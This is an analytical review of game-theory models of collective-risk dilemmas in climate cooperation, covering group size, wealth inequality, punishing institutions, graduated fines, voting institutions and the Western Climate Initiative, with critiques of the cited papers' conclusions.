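In *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, Pacheco and Santos (2024) revise their earlier assumption that risk is fixed. They model 200 countries, a fifth of them rich, and set the risk to r = (1 − η)^σ, where η is the share of groups that would succeed at that moment. In their main case, with σ = 0.5, about 83 per cent of rich and 78 per cent of poor countries cooperate, and 84 per cent of groups succeed. They report that the perceived risk at this point is below 10 per cent, whereas a fixed risk would have to exceed 25 per cent for similar success.

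The 10 per cent figure does not fit their own formulas, in which a success rate of 84 per cent gives a risk of √0.16, or 40 per cent. Contributing also costs a tenth of a country's endowment, so at a risk below 10 per cent even a country that was certain to be pivotal would expect to lose by contributing. At 40 per cent, the high level of cooperation is roughly what one would expect from the fixed-risk model. They too describe r as a perception but use it to calculate real losses.

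In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) let the cost of contributing change as well. It rises towards a maximum with defection and high risk, and falls towards a minimum with cooperation and low risk. They reason that countries acting together can develop cheaper technology, while a few acting alone bear a heavy burden. In their examples, groups of eight need five contributors, and the cost ranges from 5 to 15 per cent of the endowment.

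One set of values produces three stable outcomes, all at maximum risk: everyone defects, about 77 per cent of players cooperate at the highest cost, or about 86 per cent cooperate at the lowest cost. With other values, the risk can settle at a moderate level. For example, when defectors raise the risk a little more than twice as strongly as cooperators lower it, 70 per cent of players can cooperate at low cost, with a risk of about 0.22. As in the simpler models, universal defection at maximum risk and cost is stable for every choice of values, because a single contribution changes nothing when nobody else contributes.

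Wang and colleagues infer that a temporary subsidy might permanently move a population to a better outcome. This is plausible, because reducing the cost of contributing lowers the barrier to cooperation, and a population that has crossed it can keep cooperating after the subsidy ends. But a subsidy that covers only part of the cost cannot start cooperation in a population with no contributors, because the first contributor would still pay something and gain nothing.

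Their analysis, like that of Liu and colleagues, also assumes an infinite population, where the starting point determines the outcome because chance has no effect. In a finite population with some exploration, universal defection would last a long time but eventually end. In both models, universal defection also drives the risk to its maximum, and in Santos and Pacheco's model a population escapes defection faster when the risk is higher. A rising cost would counteract this, and how long the escape would then take cannot be calculated from either model.

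## Group size, threshold and unequal members

In a very large population of imitators, groups of six that need three contributors can sustain cooperation once the risk of disaster exceeds 0.29, while groups of 48 that need 24 contributors can do so only above 0.86. In both cases a contribution costs a tenth of the endowment and half the members have to pay, but a single contribution decides the outcome much less often in the larger group.

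### Why larger groups need a higher risk

The critical risk is c divided by the highest value of the pivotal probability Γ. The table lists this risk for c = 0.1 and a threshold of half the group. The last column shows how often groups succeed at the coexistence point if missing the threshold makes loss certain.

| N | M | Highest Γ | Critical risk, very large population | Critical risk, Z = 50 | Success at r = 1, very large population |
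|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 97% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 95% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 94% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 91% |
| 24 | 12 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 85% |
| 48 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.86 | none | 71% |

When half the population contributes, the number of contributors among a player's partners varies from group to group, with a standard deviation of about √N/2. As this spread widens, the chance of meeting exactly M − 1 contributors falls in proportion to 1/√N. For large groups the highest Γ is close to

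1 / √(2πNa(1 − a))

where a is the threshold as a share of the group, M/N. At a = 1/2 this is about 0.8/√N, so a group four times as large needs roughly twice the risk, or the same risk and a contribution that costs half as much. With c = 0.1, groups of more than 64 cannot sustain cooperation even when loss is certain.

Santos and Pacheco simulated groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48 in a population of 50, with c/r = 0.1. Cooperation was most common in the smallest groups and declined as groups grew. Cooperation is also weaker in groups of 48 because they include nearly the whole population. The finite-population factor (Z − N)/(Z − 1), which multiplies the risk term, is 0.94 for groups of four but only 0.04 for groups of 48. No level of risk is therefore enough for groups of 48 in this population, although a risk of 0.86 would be enough in a very large one.

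Pacheco and colleagues express the result in terms of the ratio N/Z, and say that a higher ratio requires a higher risk for cooperation to appear. N also matters on its own, because the pivotal probability falls with group size however large the population is. Vasconcelos (2016), in *Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation*, compared groups of 5 and 10 in a population of 200, where the ratio is small in both cases, and cooperation still appeared at a lower risk in the smaller groups. The formula gives critical risks of about 0.27 for groups of 5 and 0.39 for groups of 10.

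### A fixed number or a fixed share

The square-root rule applies when the threshold grows with the group. If two contributors are enough for a group of any size, the highest Γ falls only from 0.44 in groups of four to 0.37 in groups of 48, and the critical risk in a very large population rises only from 0.23 to 0.27.

Santos and Pacheco report that larger groups also inhibit cooperation when the threshold is fixed. The share of players who cooperate does fall, with the coexistence point at r = 1 dropping from 80 per cent in groups of four to 7 per cent in groups of 48. But groups of 48 need only 4 per cent of their members to contribute, and they still succeed 88 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for groups of four. The coordination barrier also falls, from 3.6 per cent of the population to 0.2 per cent. Larger groups therefore cooperate less mostly because they need a smaller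 share of their members to contribute.

The case for small groups therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the threshold grows with the group. That is reasonable for emissions, since more countries have more to cut. Santos and Pacheco expect most real problems to fall between the two cases.

They conclude that regional agreements may work better than world summits. In the model, however, each group has its own threshold and its own disaster, so a group of six that reaches its threshold is safe whatever the other groups do. In reality, a region that cuts its emissions still suffers from climate change if the others do not cut theirs, because the outcome depends on what all 200 countries emit, however they are grouped for negotiations. The conclusion therefore fits local problems, such as a shared river or fishery, better than the global one that motivated the model.

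### Stricter thresholds

With the group size fixed at six, a higher threshold raises both equilibria. These are the values for a very large population with c = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

| Contributors needed | Barrier xL | Coexistence point xR | Groups that succeed at xR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.28 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 97% |
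| 6 | 0.72 | 1 | 100% |

This is because the peak of Γ, at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1), moves to the right as M rises. If the group needs only two contributors, a contribution is most likely to matter when few others contribute, so cooperation starts easily but stops being worthwhile at a lower level of cooperation. If the group needs five, contributing is rarely worthwhile until most players already do it, but it then stays worthwhile until nearly everyone does.

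Santos and Pacheco recommend small groups with demanding targets partly for this reason. The success rates in the table, though, apply only to populations that have already passed the barrier. Demanding targets help those populations but can keep others from passing it. In a population of 50 with 1 per cent exploration and r = 0.5, group achievement is 72 per cent when groups need three contributors. When they need all six, the same calculation gives well under 1 per cent, because copying favours cooperation only once about 37 players are cooperating.

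### When the group needs everyone

The last row of the table is a special case. If M = N, a player is pivotal only when all her partners contribute, so Γ = x^(N−1) and

fC − fD = b(r·x^(N−1) − c)

This difference rises with x, so it crosses zero only once, at x = (c/r)^(1/(N−1)). For N = 6, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that is 0.2^(1/5), or about 0.72. Cooperation dies out below this point and spreads above it until everyone contributes. Full cooperation is stable whenever r exceeds c, so here a risk just above 0.10 is enough.

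A rule that requires everyone to contribute removes the temptation to free-ride, because the group fails if any member does not contribute. Members still face a severe coordination problem, which grows with group size. At the same cost and risk, the barrier is 0.86 for groups of 12 and 0.97 for groups of 48.

### When one group contains everyone

If N = Z, the factor (Z − N)/(Z − 1) is zero and the risk term disappears, so fC − fD = −cb whatever the risk, the threshold or the number of cooperators. Putting this into the gradient of selection gives

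G(k) = −(k/Z) × ((Z − k)/Z) × tanh(βcb/2)

which is negative for every mixed population. This follows from the formulas alone, and no choice of risk can change it. The case also describes a handful of AI companies exposed to one shared disaster.

Combining the two limits shows how much the result depends on imitation. Suppose a population consists of six players with 100 units each, all of whom must contribute, with c = 0.1 and r = 0.5. While all six pay, each keeps 90. If one stops, the group fails, and she expects 50 while the other five expect 40 each. Everyone is worse off, but she now earns more than the others, so the imitation rule favours copying her. A player who compared her own two options would keep paying, because stopping would cost her 40 units.

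Pacheco and Santos observe that at a world climate summit the group size N is close to the population size Z, with both around 200. Payoff imitation offers no positive solution at that scale, but 200 reasoning players could still settle on one of the one-shot equilibria with exactly the threshold number of contributors, M. Pacheco and Santos's claim that game theory offers no positive solution for such a summit is therefore too strong.

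### Overlapping groups of different sizes

The groups described so far all had the same size and formed at random. Santos and Pacheco also placed 500 players on scale-free networks, in which most players have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. Each player and her neighbours formed a group, so someone with six neighbours took part in seven groups. The average group had seven members, the smallest had four, and every group needed three contributors.

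Compared with randomly formed groups of seven, the networks raised the coexistence point considerably at high risk and lowered the barrier slightly. Santos and Pacheco attribute this to the position of the hubs. With a fixed threshold, the large groups around hubs succeed easily, so hubs do well. When a hub cooperates, players in the smaller groups copy her, which helps those groups meet a threshold that is demanding for their size. The benefit was smaller when the threshold grew in proportion to group size, and Pacheco and colleagues note that the feedback disappears at lower risk.

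Hubs are influential partly because the model adds up each player's payoffs from all her games instead of averaging them. A hub, whether she cooperates or defects, therefore earns more partly because she plays more often. Santos and Pacheco calculated the gradients with cooperators placed at random on the network. In an evolving population, copying between neighbours would tend to produce clusters, and the gradients do not show how often groups would succeed once clusters form.

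### Rich and poor members

Vasconcelos describes a model of unequal wealth that he developed with Santos, Pacheco and Simon Levin. Of 200 players, 40 are rich and hold 2.5 units each, and 160 are poor and hold 0.625 each. Each contributor pays a tenth of their endowment, and a group of six must collect 0.3 units, which equals three average contributions. A rich contributor gives as much as four poor ones, so one rich and one poor contributor can meet the threshold together, but a group without rich members needs five of its six to pay.

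When players copy rich and poor alike, or only moderately prefer to copy their own class, the rich contribute more often than the poor. At a risk of 0.2, 57 per cent of the rich and 46 per cent of the poor contribute. At 0.3 the figures are 78 and 69 per cent.

The pivotal probability explains the direction of this gap. A rich player's payment can close a shortfall of up to 0.25 units, while a poor player's can close one of at most 0.0625, so the rich player's payment decides the outcome at least as often. Her larger endowment does not by itself favour contributing, because it raises the cost and the possible loss in the same proportion.

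The model also includes homophily, the tendency to copy people like oneself. With full homophily, players copy only members of their own wealth class. At a risk of 0.2, cooperation collapses in both classes and only 0.4 per cent of groups succeed. At a risk of 0.3, the rich contribute but the poor do not. A group would then need two rich members to succeed, so only about a third of groups would do so even if every rich player contributed.

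Vasconcelos concludes that successful rich players can draw the poor into cooperation, and that segregation should therefore be avoided. But the players compare absolute payoffs, and a rich player is always ahead. At a risk of 0.2, a rich cooperator whose groups always fail still averages 1.75 units, while a poor player can never have more than 0.625. With the model's intensity of selection (β = 5), a poor player who compares herself with any rich player copies her more than 99 per cent of the time, whether the rich player contributes or defects. The poor therefore copy the rich because they are wealthier, and full homophily prevents this. If players compared the share of their endowment they had kept, mixing the classes might help much less.

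A few players who always contribute can partly make up for segregation. With full homophily and a risk of 0.2, Vasconcelos made a tenth of one class contribute permanently. Four permanent contributors among the rich raised the success rate from 0.4 to 22 per cent, while sixteen among the poor, who together paid the same amount, raised it to 58 per cent. Permanent contributors give others in their class somebody to copy and make it more likely that one further payment is decisive. This helped more among the poor because they had stopped contributing.

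Cooperation survives segregation better in Pacheco and Santos's later version, where the risk falls as more groups succeed. Moving from no homophily to full homophily lowers group achievement by about a quarter. Nearly all the rich still contribute, but the share of the poor who contribute drops from 78 to about 25 per cent. Pacheco and Santos attribute this resilience to the link between risk and success. But by their formula, the lower success rate implies a risk of roughly 0.6, three times the fixed risk at which cooperation collapsed, so the higher risk alone may explain much of the resilience.

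Inequality looks more harmful when players learn from their own results. In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues simulated independent reinforcement learners, which repeat actions that have paid off. Unequal wealth reduced cooperation, and over time the rich became richer and the poor poorer. Differences in individual risk also reduced cooperation. These learners do not copy richer players, so the finding is consistent with the idea that such copying causes much of the earlier result, although the models also differ in other ways.

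Experiments have not settled whether rich or poor members contribute more. Vasconcelos cites one by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, with groups of six students and a 50 per cent risk, in which the rich sometimes made up for lower contributions by the poor. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* instead reports that the poor contributed disproportionately. Each group of four had two members with £20 and two with £10, and the experimenters varied whether merit or luck determined who received which amount.

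Inequality can also make it harder to agree on a fair contribution. *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes an experiment in which pairs of students repeatedly tried to reach a threshold. Pairs with equal endowments quickly settled on equal contributions, but unequal pairs took longer and sometimes missed the threshold because an equal split was no longer the obvious choice.

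## Local and global institutions that punish

In a very large population, groups of four that need three contributors can sustain cooperation only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 0.23, assuming that contributing costs a tenth of the endowment. At lower risk, players who copy more successful players need another reason to contribute. In *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) asked whether fines could provide one when the players have to fund the system of fines themselves, and whether one institution for the whole population works better than a separate one for each group.

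### Cooperators, punishers and defectors

Their model adds a third strategy, the punisher, who contributes and also pays a tax to an institution with a quorum. The payoffs are:

- Cooperator: b(1 − c) if at least M members of the group contribute, and b(1 − r − c) on average if fewer do.
- Punisher: the cooperator's payoff minus the tax.
- Defector: the cooperator's payoff plus cb, minus the fine if the institution operates.

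The population has 100 players in groups of four. To reach the threshold, at least three members of a group must contribute, either as cooperators or as punishers. Contributing costs 10% of a player's endowment. Punishers also pay a tax of 3%, and a player fined by an institution loses 30%. At a risk of 0.2, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Three or more contribute | Fewer than three contribute |
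|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 90 | 70 |
| Punisher | 87 | 67 |
| Defector, no institution | 100 | 80 |
| Defector, with institution | 70 | 50 |

In both versions of the model, an institution needs a quorum of 25 per cent punishers. That is one of the four group members for a local institution and 25 of the 100 players for a global one. "Local" refers to the group rather than to geography, because groups form at random and a punisher brings an institution to whichever group she joins.

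A punisher always earns 3 units less than a cooperator in the same position, so paying the tax is never in a player's own interest in a single game. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

### Results at low and high risk

Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated group achievement with an intensity of selection of β = 5 and an exploration rate of 1 per cent.

| Risk r | Global institution | Local institutions |
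|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At a risk of 0.5, well above the critical value, most groups succeed even without an institution, so neither version can improve the outcome much. The two versions differ strikingly at a risk of 0.2, just below the critical value. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider this the relevant case for climate change, because they think people perceive the risk as low.

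### How the global institution undoes itself

Once a global institution has 25 punishers, every defector pays the fine. A punisher then earns at least 17 units more than a defector, and a cooperator at least 20 more, so nearly all the defectors disappear.

The punishers are now paying for an institution with almost no one left to fine, and they earn 3 units less than cooperators. This difference is small enough that when the two types compare payoffs, a punisher turns into a cooperator only about 1.16 times as often as the reverse. But it persists, and if 40 players are punishers when the defectors disappear, their number will typically fall below 25 after roughly ten turns per player. The fines then stop, defectors spread again because the risk alone is too low to deter them, and the population returns to near-universal defection.

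This cycle explains why a global institution does not last, but the figure of 0.05 per cent also reflects how rarely one forms. With 1 per cent exploration, a population of defectors contains three or four contributors on average. If groups form at random, about 0.04 per cent of them will include three contributors. These chance groupings can therefore produce nearly all the reported success without the institution.

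Punishers are very unlikely to reach the quorum, because below it each one pays 13 units more than a defector and gets almost nothing in return. If one punisher appears among 99 defectors, the chance that copying alone raises the number of punishers to 25 before they die out is about one in five million.

### Why local institutions survive

A local institution can have an effect with only a few punishers. The table shows how much the average defector pays in fines for a given number of punishers in the population.

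| Punishers among the 100 players | 1 | 6 | 13 | 24 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fine, local institutions | 0.9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 26.5 |
| Average fine, global institution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Local institutions can work with fewer than 25 punishers, while a global institution needs at least 25, at which point it is stricter than the local ones. Each new punisher also makes defection slightly less profitable, which helps the next one. At a risk of 0.2, the chance that a single punisher's followers grow to 25 is about one in a thousand with local institutions, thousands of times higher than with a global one.

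Local institutions do not solve the second-order free-rider problem. Cooperators still earn 3 units more than punishers and displace them. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that neither version is robust to free-riding. Punishers survive because exploration keeps producing new ones. At an exploration rate of 1 per cent, displacement and exploration balance at about six punishers.

Six punishers are far too few to meet the global quorum, but in the local version they reduce the average defector's payoff by 5.2 units, about half of what she saves by not contributing. This lowers the critical risk from about 0.23 to about 0.11. At a risk of 0.2, a population of mostly cooperators, a few punishers and some defectors can then persist. This also helps explain why Vasconcelos and colleagues find that both kinds of institution work better when players explore more, since more exploration produces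 more punishers.

The number of punishers fluctuates, however, and cooperation sometimes collapses in the local version too. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, repeated the calculation with the same values and again found that 56.6 per cent of groups succeed on average. Vasconcelos is a co-author, so the check is not fully independent. They also found that the population spends much of its time in states with many defectors, so the average combines long periods in which most groups succeed with long periods in which very few do. When they rewarded contributors instead of fining defectors, the average rose to 99.87 per cent.

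### When one punisher is enough

In a group of four, one person is enough to meet a quorum of 25 per cent. By paying 3 units, that person can fine every defector in the group 30 units, three times what each saved by not contributing. If all three partners defect, they lose 90 units in total. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, by comparison, it cost 1 unit to take 3 from a free-rider.

The global institution can impose equally large fines per unit spent, since its 25 punishers pay 75 units and can impose fines of up to 2,250. Cheap fines alone therefore do not explain the advantage of local institutions. They matter in combination with the low quorum, which lets one player start an institution alone.

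Changing either assumption weakens the result considerably. If a group of four needed two punishers, fewer than 1 per cent of defectors would be fined with six punishers in the population, instead of 17 per cent. If one punisher were still enough but the fine were only 10 units, equal to the cost of contributing, six punishers would lower the critical risk only to about 0.19.

Larger groups also require more punishers. In a group of eight, a quorum of 25 per cent is two people, and six punishers in the population would lead to fines for about 6 per cent of defectors. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested larger groups and report that local institutions keep a significant advantage across a wide range of group sizes. The advantage has to disappear as the group size N approaches the population size Z, because the local institution then becomes a global one.

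Another test used a milder fine in a population of 40 with groups of ten. The quorum was three punishers, the tax was 2 units, and the fine was 10. Even with no risk of disaster, defectors were in the minority for a significant amount of time. But this test included only punishers and defectors, leaving out the cooperators who skip the tax, who undermine the institution in the main model.

Sun and colleagues point out that local incentives require additional information, but the comparison leaves out the cost of collecting it. A global institution would also have to find out who defected, but it could share the expense among more funders. Later work has changed the design of the institution. For instance, *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* lets group members vote on whether the institution rewards or punishes.

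### A separate disaster for every group

Each group has its own threshold and its own disaster, as in Santos and Pacheco's model, and here that affects the comparison between local and global institutions. The global institution fines defectors throughout the population, but the population as a whole has no threshold.

Suppose that all 100 players faced a single disaster, which they could avert only if 75 of them contributed. Risk would then give cooperators no advantage, just as when all players belong to one group. Only fines could make cooperators better off than defectors, and local fines exceed the cost of contributing only when there are at least 13 punishers. Once defectors were rare, cooperators would again displace punishers until only about six punishers remained. Local institutions would therefore follow the same cycle as the global one, but with the turning point at 13 punishers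 instead of 25. They would still be easier to start, because copying would favour punishers over defectors once there were 17 punishers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reply in part that the threshold M can stand for an intermediate target. They do not expect a small group to solve climate change on its own, and propose that small groups pursue modest, short-term goals and revise them often. How much groups cooperate in these smaller games then determines whether the long-term problem gets solved.

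This is a good reason for groups to have separate thresholds, but it does not explain why they would face separate disasters. Risk would work as it does in the model only if a group that missed its target bore the loss alone, as with local pollution or the withdrawal of a subsidy. Even a loss like this may not be enough to get groups to the target. In Milinski and Innocenti's experiment, groups that lost money for each missed interim target reached the final one about as often as groups that lost nothing for missing them.

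In *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012), players on a square grid share a public good with others up to a certain distance away, but can punish only within a distance that may be shorter. The coverage coefficient is the probability that two randomly chosen players in the same game can punish each other. The good is linear, with no threshold or disaster, and players may stay out of the game for a fixed payoff.

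Some players in this model punish defectors directly and pay for each punishment. Others pay a fixed amount into a pool that does the punishing. When coverage falls, defectors pay less in fines, but the cost of funding the pool stays the same, so small changes in coverage can abruptly change the outcome. If the pool also fines players who do not pay into it, it maintains the public good at high coverage. At intermediate coverage, direct punishment maintains it, and at low coverage neither does. Without fines for not funding the pool, the model follows a familiar cycle in which cooperators who do not punish gradually replace those who do, and defectors then return.

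Bodnar and Salathé conclude that the commons "always benefits from sanctioning institutions with long reach". This need not conflict with the case for local institutions, because the two models vary different things. Bodnar and Salathé's model has no quorum, so reach can increase without requiring more funders, whereas wider reach in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model comes with a much larger quorum. The local institutions in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model also reach everyone who affects the group's success. If 100 players shared one climate, an institution for a group of four would cover only three of each member's 99 fellow players. Together, the models suggest that an institution should have a long reach but need only a few funders to start.

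Some evidence also supports dividing players into groups when part of the benefit crosses group boundaries. Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues (2019), in *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods*, studied coalitions that cannot punish anyone. In their main example, half of a coalition's benefit goes to its members and half to everybody, including outsiders. If players copy successful players, a single coalition always loses its cooperators. Several overlapping coalitions attract more members and sustain more cooperation, because players can see that members of cooperative coalitions do better than members of uncooperative ones.

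This result depends on half of the benefit staying inside the coalition. For a pure global good, such as a stable climate, dividing players into coalitions would not by itself give imitators a reason to cooperate.

### The Western Climate Initiative

Vasconcelos and colleagues mention one real local initiative, the Western Climate Initiative, in which North American states and provinces planned a joint carbon market. In such a market, governments limit total emissions and companies must hold an allowance for every tonne they emit. Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the initiative had started with a few US states and grown to include Canadian and Mexican members. They warned that larger groups are harder to coordinate.

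By then the initiative had already shrunk. It began in 2007, and at its peak the plan involved seven US states and four Canadian provinces. Wikipedia's *Western Climate Initiative* lists the Mexican states only as observers. KQED's *Another One Bites the Dust?* reported in January 2011 that the market would probably include only California and three provinces, and that Arizona's governor had already withdrawn her state from it by executive order. According to Naylor Network, six states left the initiative altogether that November, leaving California as the only US state.

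The initiative had the kind of goal that Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend, to cut regional emissions to 15 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. Most of its US members left in 2011. Their departure is consistent with the warning about large groups, but it is weak evidence for the model's explanation. Power Magazine reported that lawmakers in Utah, for example, had urged the governor to withdraw because of the possible effects on the economy and consumers. They objected to the cost of contributing, which would have been a problem in a small group too.

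California and Québec linked their markets in 2014. Washington, one of the states that had left, started a market in 2023 and signed an agreement in June 2026 to join theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *California and Washington to join forces on carbon markets* (2026) reports that the two states aim to hold their first joint auctions in 2027. California and Québec still have legal steps to complete, and Mondaq's *California's Cap-and-Invest Overhaul and the Expansion of North America's Largest Carbon Market* cites market commentators who consider mid-to-late 2027 or early 2028 more realistic.

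The surviving organisation only loosely resembles the institution in the model. According to WCI, Inc.'s *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it is a non-profit company that runs a registry and auctions for the participating governments and hires an independent market monitor. The governments fund it, as punishers fund the institution in the model, and its 2025 budget was $14.1 million. But it does not fine governments that refuse to limit emissions, and each participating government enforces its own rules against the companies within its borders.

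Washington also has a reason to join that the model omits. In 2025, an allowance cost an average of about $61 at Washington's auctions and $28 at the joint auctions of California and Québec, so linking the markets should make it cheaper for Washington's companies to comply. In the model, group members never gain by trading with each other. They contribute only because they might otherwise lose their endowments or pay a fine.

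## Graduated fines, elected institutions and shared protection

When players fund their own system of fines, contributors who skip the tax earn more than those who pay it and gradually displace them, until the fines stop. Three later designs address this problem. One makes the fine and the tax depend on how many players defect, another lets the funders vote on whether to reward or punish, and a third replaces fines and rewards with a safeguard that covers everyone in the group.

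### Fines that grow with free-riding

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared resources successfully, and listed the principles behind their rules. One of these, according to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, is graduated sanctions, where the penalty for breaking a rule depends on the seriousness and context of the offence. *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) added a version of this idea to Vasconcelos and colleagues' model.

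The strategies and most of the values stay the same, including groups of four that need three contributors. But the fine now depends on D, the number of defectors in the group, and is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−g(D − (N − M))))

where g sets the steepness. N − M is the largest number of defectors that a group can contain and still reach its threshold (here one), and the fine rises fastest around that number. The tax can follow the same curve. For a fair comparison, Couto and colleagues keep the average over the possible numbers of defectors equal to the fixed fine of 30 units and the fixed tax of 3. With a steep curve (g = 5) and an average over zero to four defectors, the amounts are as follows.

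| Defectors in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine for each defector | – | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Graduated fine for each defector | – | 21 | 43 | 43 |
| Fixed tax for each punisher | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Graduated tax for each punisher | 0.03 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Couto and colleagues find that when risk is low, graduated fines and taxes together more than triple the share of groups that succeed, and local institutions still do better than a single global one.

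The graduated fine helps a population escape from universal defection. In a population of only punishers and defectors, ignoring the risk of disaster, punishers start to earn more than defectors once there are 17 of them under the fixed scheme, but only 12 under the graduated fine. The graduated tax doesn't help at this stage, because a punisher surrounded by defectors pays more than 3 units. When the fine and the tax are both graduated, the threshold is 13 punishers.

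The graduated tax matters once most defectors are gone. Even if 5 per cent of the population still defects, a punisher pays only about 0.35 units on average instead of 3. Punishers and cooperators then do almost equally well, so chance and exploration keep many punishers in the population. In Couto and colleagues' simulations at a risk of 0.15, graduated fines alone mainly increased the number of cooperators. Punishers became notably more common only when the tax was graduated too.

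This depends on an institution costing almost nothing when everyone complies. Some costs fall when there are fewer offenders, but someone still has to check for them. The company behind the Western Climate Initiative, for instance, has to run its registry and pay its market monitor however well firms comply.

Couto and colleagues also describe graduated punishment as less severe than fixed punishment, which is true when most of the population cooperates. A defector is then usually the only one in her group and pays 21 units instead of 30. When defectors are common, the graduated fine is harsher, which is why it works better there.

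The model also captures only part of Ostrom's principle. Contributions are all or nothing, so every defector commits the same offence, and the fine can vary only with what the rest of the group does. A defector's fine doubles when a second member defects, although her own behaviour hasn't changed.

Earlier models give conflicting results on whether graduated punishment helps. Couto and colleagues cite a model by Iwasa and Lee in which fines that grow with the offence maximise the players' total payoff, but it assumes that punishing costs nothing and that strategies do not evolve. They also cite a model by Shimao and Nakamaru in which strict punishment works better than graduated punishment among players on a network. Couto and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of dilemma.

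### Institutions that vote

*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* adds a fourth strategy, the rewarder. Punishers and rewarders both contribute 10 units to the common goal and pay a tax of 3. Groups have eight members and need six contributors. If at least two members pay the tax, whether they are punishers or rewarders, the group gets an institution with a budget of twice the tax collected.

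The funders then vote. If most are punishers, the defectors together lose an amount equal to the budget. If most are rewarders, all contributors share the budget equally, including cooperators who paid no tax. In a tie, half the budget goes to each purpose. Nobody votes strategically, so a punisher always votes to punish, even in a group without defectors.

These institutions are much weaker than the local ones in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model, where a tax of 3 units could cost defectors 90. Here two funders who pay 6 units have 12 to use, so the improvement is modest. The table gives the risk at which half of all groups succeed in a population of 140.

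| Type of local institution | Risk at which half of groups succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Fines only | 0.695 |
| Rewards only | 0.675 |
| Elected | 0.640 |

Rewards alone account for about two-thirds of the reduction from 0.755 to 0.640.

Populations also escape universal defection mainly through rewards. In simulations with a risk of 0.8, they escaped through a rise in rewarders about five times as often as through a rise in punishers. This is because rewarders fall less far behind defectors. In a group with six defectors, two rewarders split the 12 units between them and end up 7 units behind each defector, while two punishers spread the same 12 units over the six defectors and end up 11 behind.

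Once cooperation is established, the votes are more evenly divided. At the same risk, a population of 70 settles around 52 cooperators, 7 rewarders, 6 punishers and 5 defectors. If groups form at random from this mixture, about 16 per cent choose rewards, 12 per cent choose fines and 17 per cent tie. The rest have too few funders to set up an institution. More than half of all groups contain no defector, so fines have no effect in some of the groups that choose them.

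The paper attributes the advantage of elected institutions to the extra ways out of defection. A population can move away from defection through rewarders, punishers or a mixture, and one funder of each kind is enough for a quorum.

But adding a strategy also changes what players do when they explore. A defector who explores picks one of the other strategies at random. She becomes a funder half the time if there is one kind of funder, and two-thirds of the time if there are two. A cooperator who explores becomes a defector half the time in the first case and a third of the time in the second. Both changes favour the elected institution even if the vote has no value. The comparison in the table does not separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the vote, but a model with two identical kinds of rewarder would.

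### Protection that covers free-riders

Li and colleagues propose a safeguard that, if enough players pay for it, lowers the risk of disaster for the whole group, including defectors. The design doesn't fine defectors or reward contributors. Their example is a network for detecting epidemics across borders, which works only if enough countries take part but then also protects those that don't.

Unlike the basic collective-risk dilemma, their game has no contribution threshold. In groups of five, each contributor pays 1 unit into a pool that more than doubles in value before everyone shares it. She gets back 0.46 units of her own payment, so contributing costs her 0.54. The risk of disaster rises with each defector, to 75 per cent with one and 94 per cent with two. If disaster strikes, every member loses 4 units.

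Besides defectors and ordinary cooperators, there are protective cooperators, who contribute and also pay 0.4 units towards the safeguard, whether or not it operates. If a group has at least two of them, the safeguard removes a fixed fraction of the risk, called its effectiveness. On average, a protective cooperator earns

LωΨ − k

more than an ordinary one, where L is the loss of 4 units, ω (omega) is the effectiveness and k is the cost of 0.4. Ψ (psi) is the probability that exactly one of her partners is a protective cooperator, weighted by the risk that such groups face. As in the basic dilemma, her payment matters only when it decides the outcome.

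Below an effectiveness of about 0.53, the population ends up with either all defectors or all ordinary cooperators. Above that level, for example at 0.9, it can also settle into a stable mixture of defectors and protective cooperators.

| Stable outcome | Average payoff | Effect on a player who does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | −4.0 | A contributor pays 0.54 and lowers her expected loss by 0.01 |
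| Half defect, half are protective cooperators | −0.6 | An ordinary cooperator pays 0.54 and lowers her expected loss by 0.06 |
| Everyone is an ordinary cooperator | 1.3 | A defector saves 0.54 and raises her expected loss by 3.0 |

The mixture is stable because each of its two strategies does better when it becomes rarer. If protective cooperators become more common, most groups already have a safeguard and don't need another cooperator, so defectors do better. If protective cooperators become less common, adding one is often decisive in a group that faces a high risk, so they do better than defectors.

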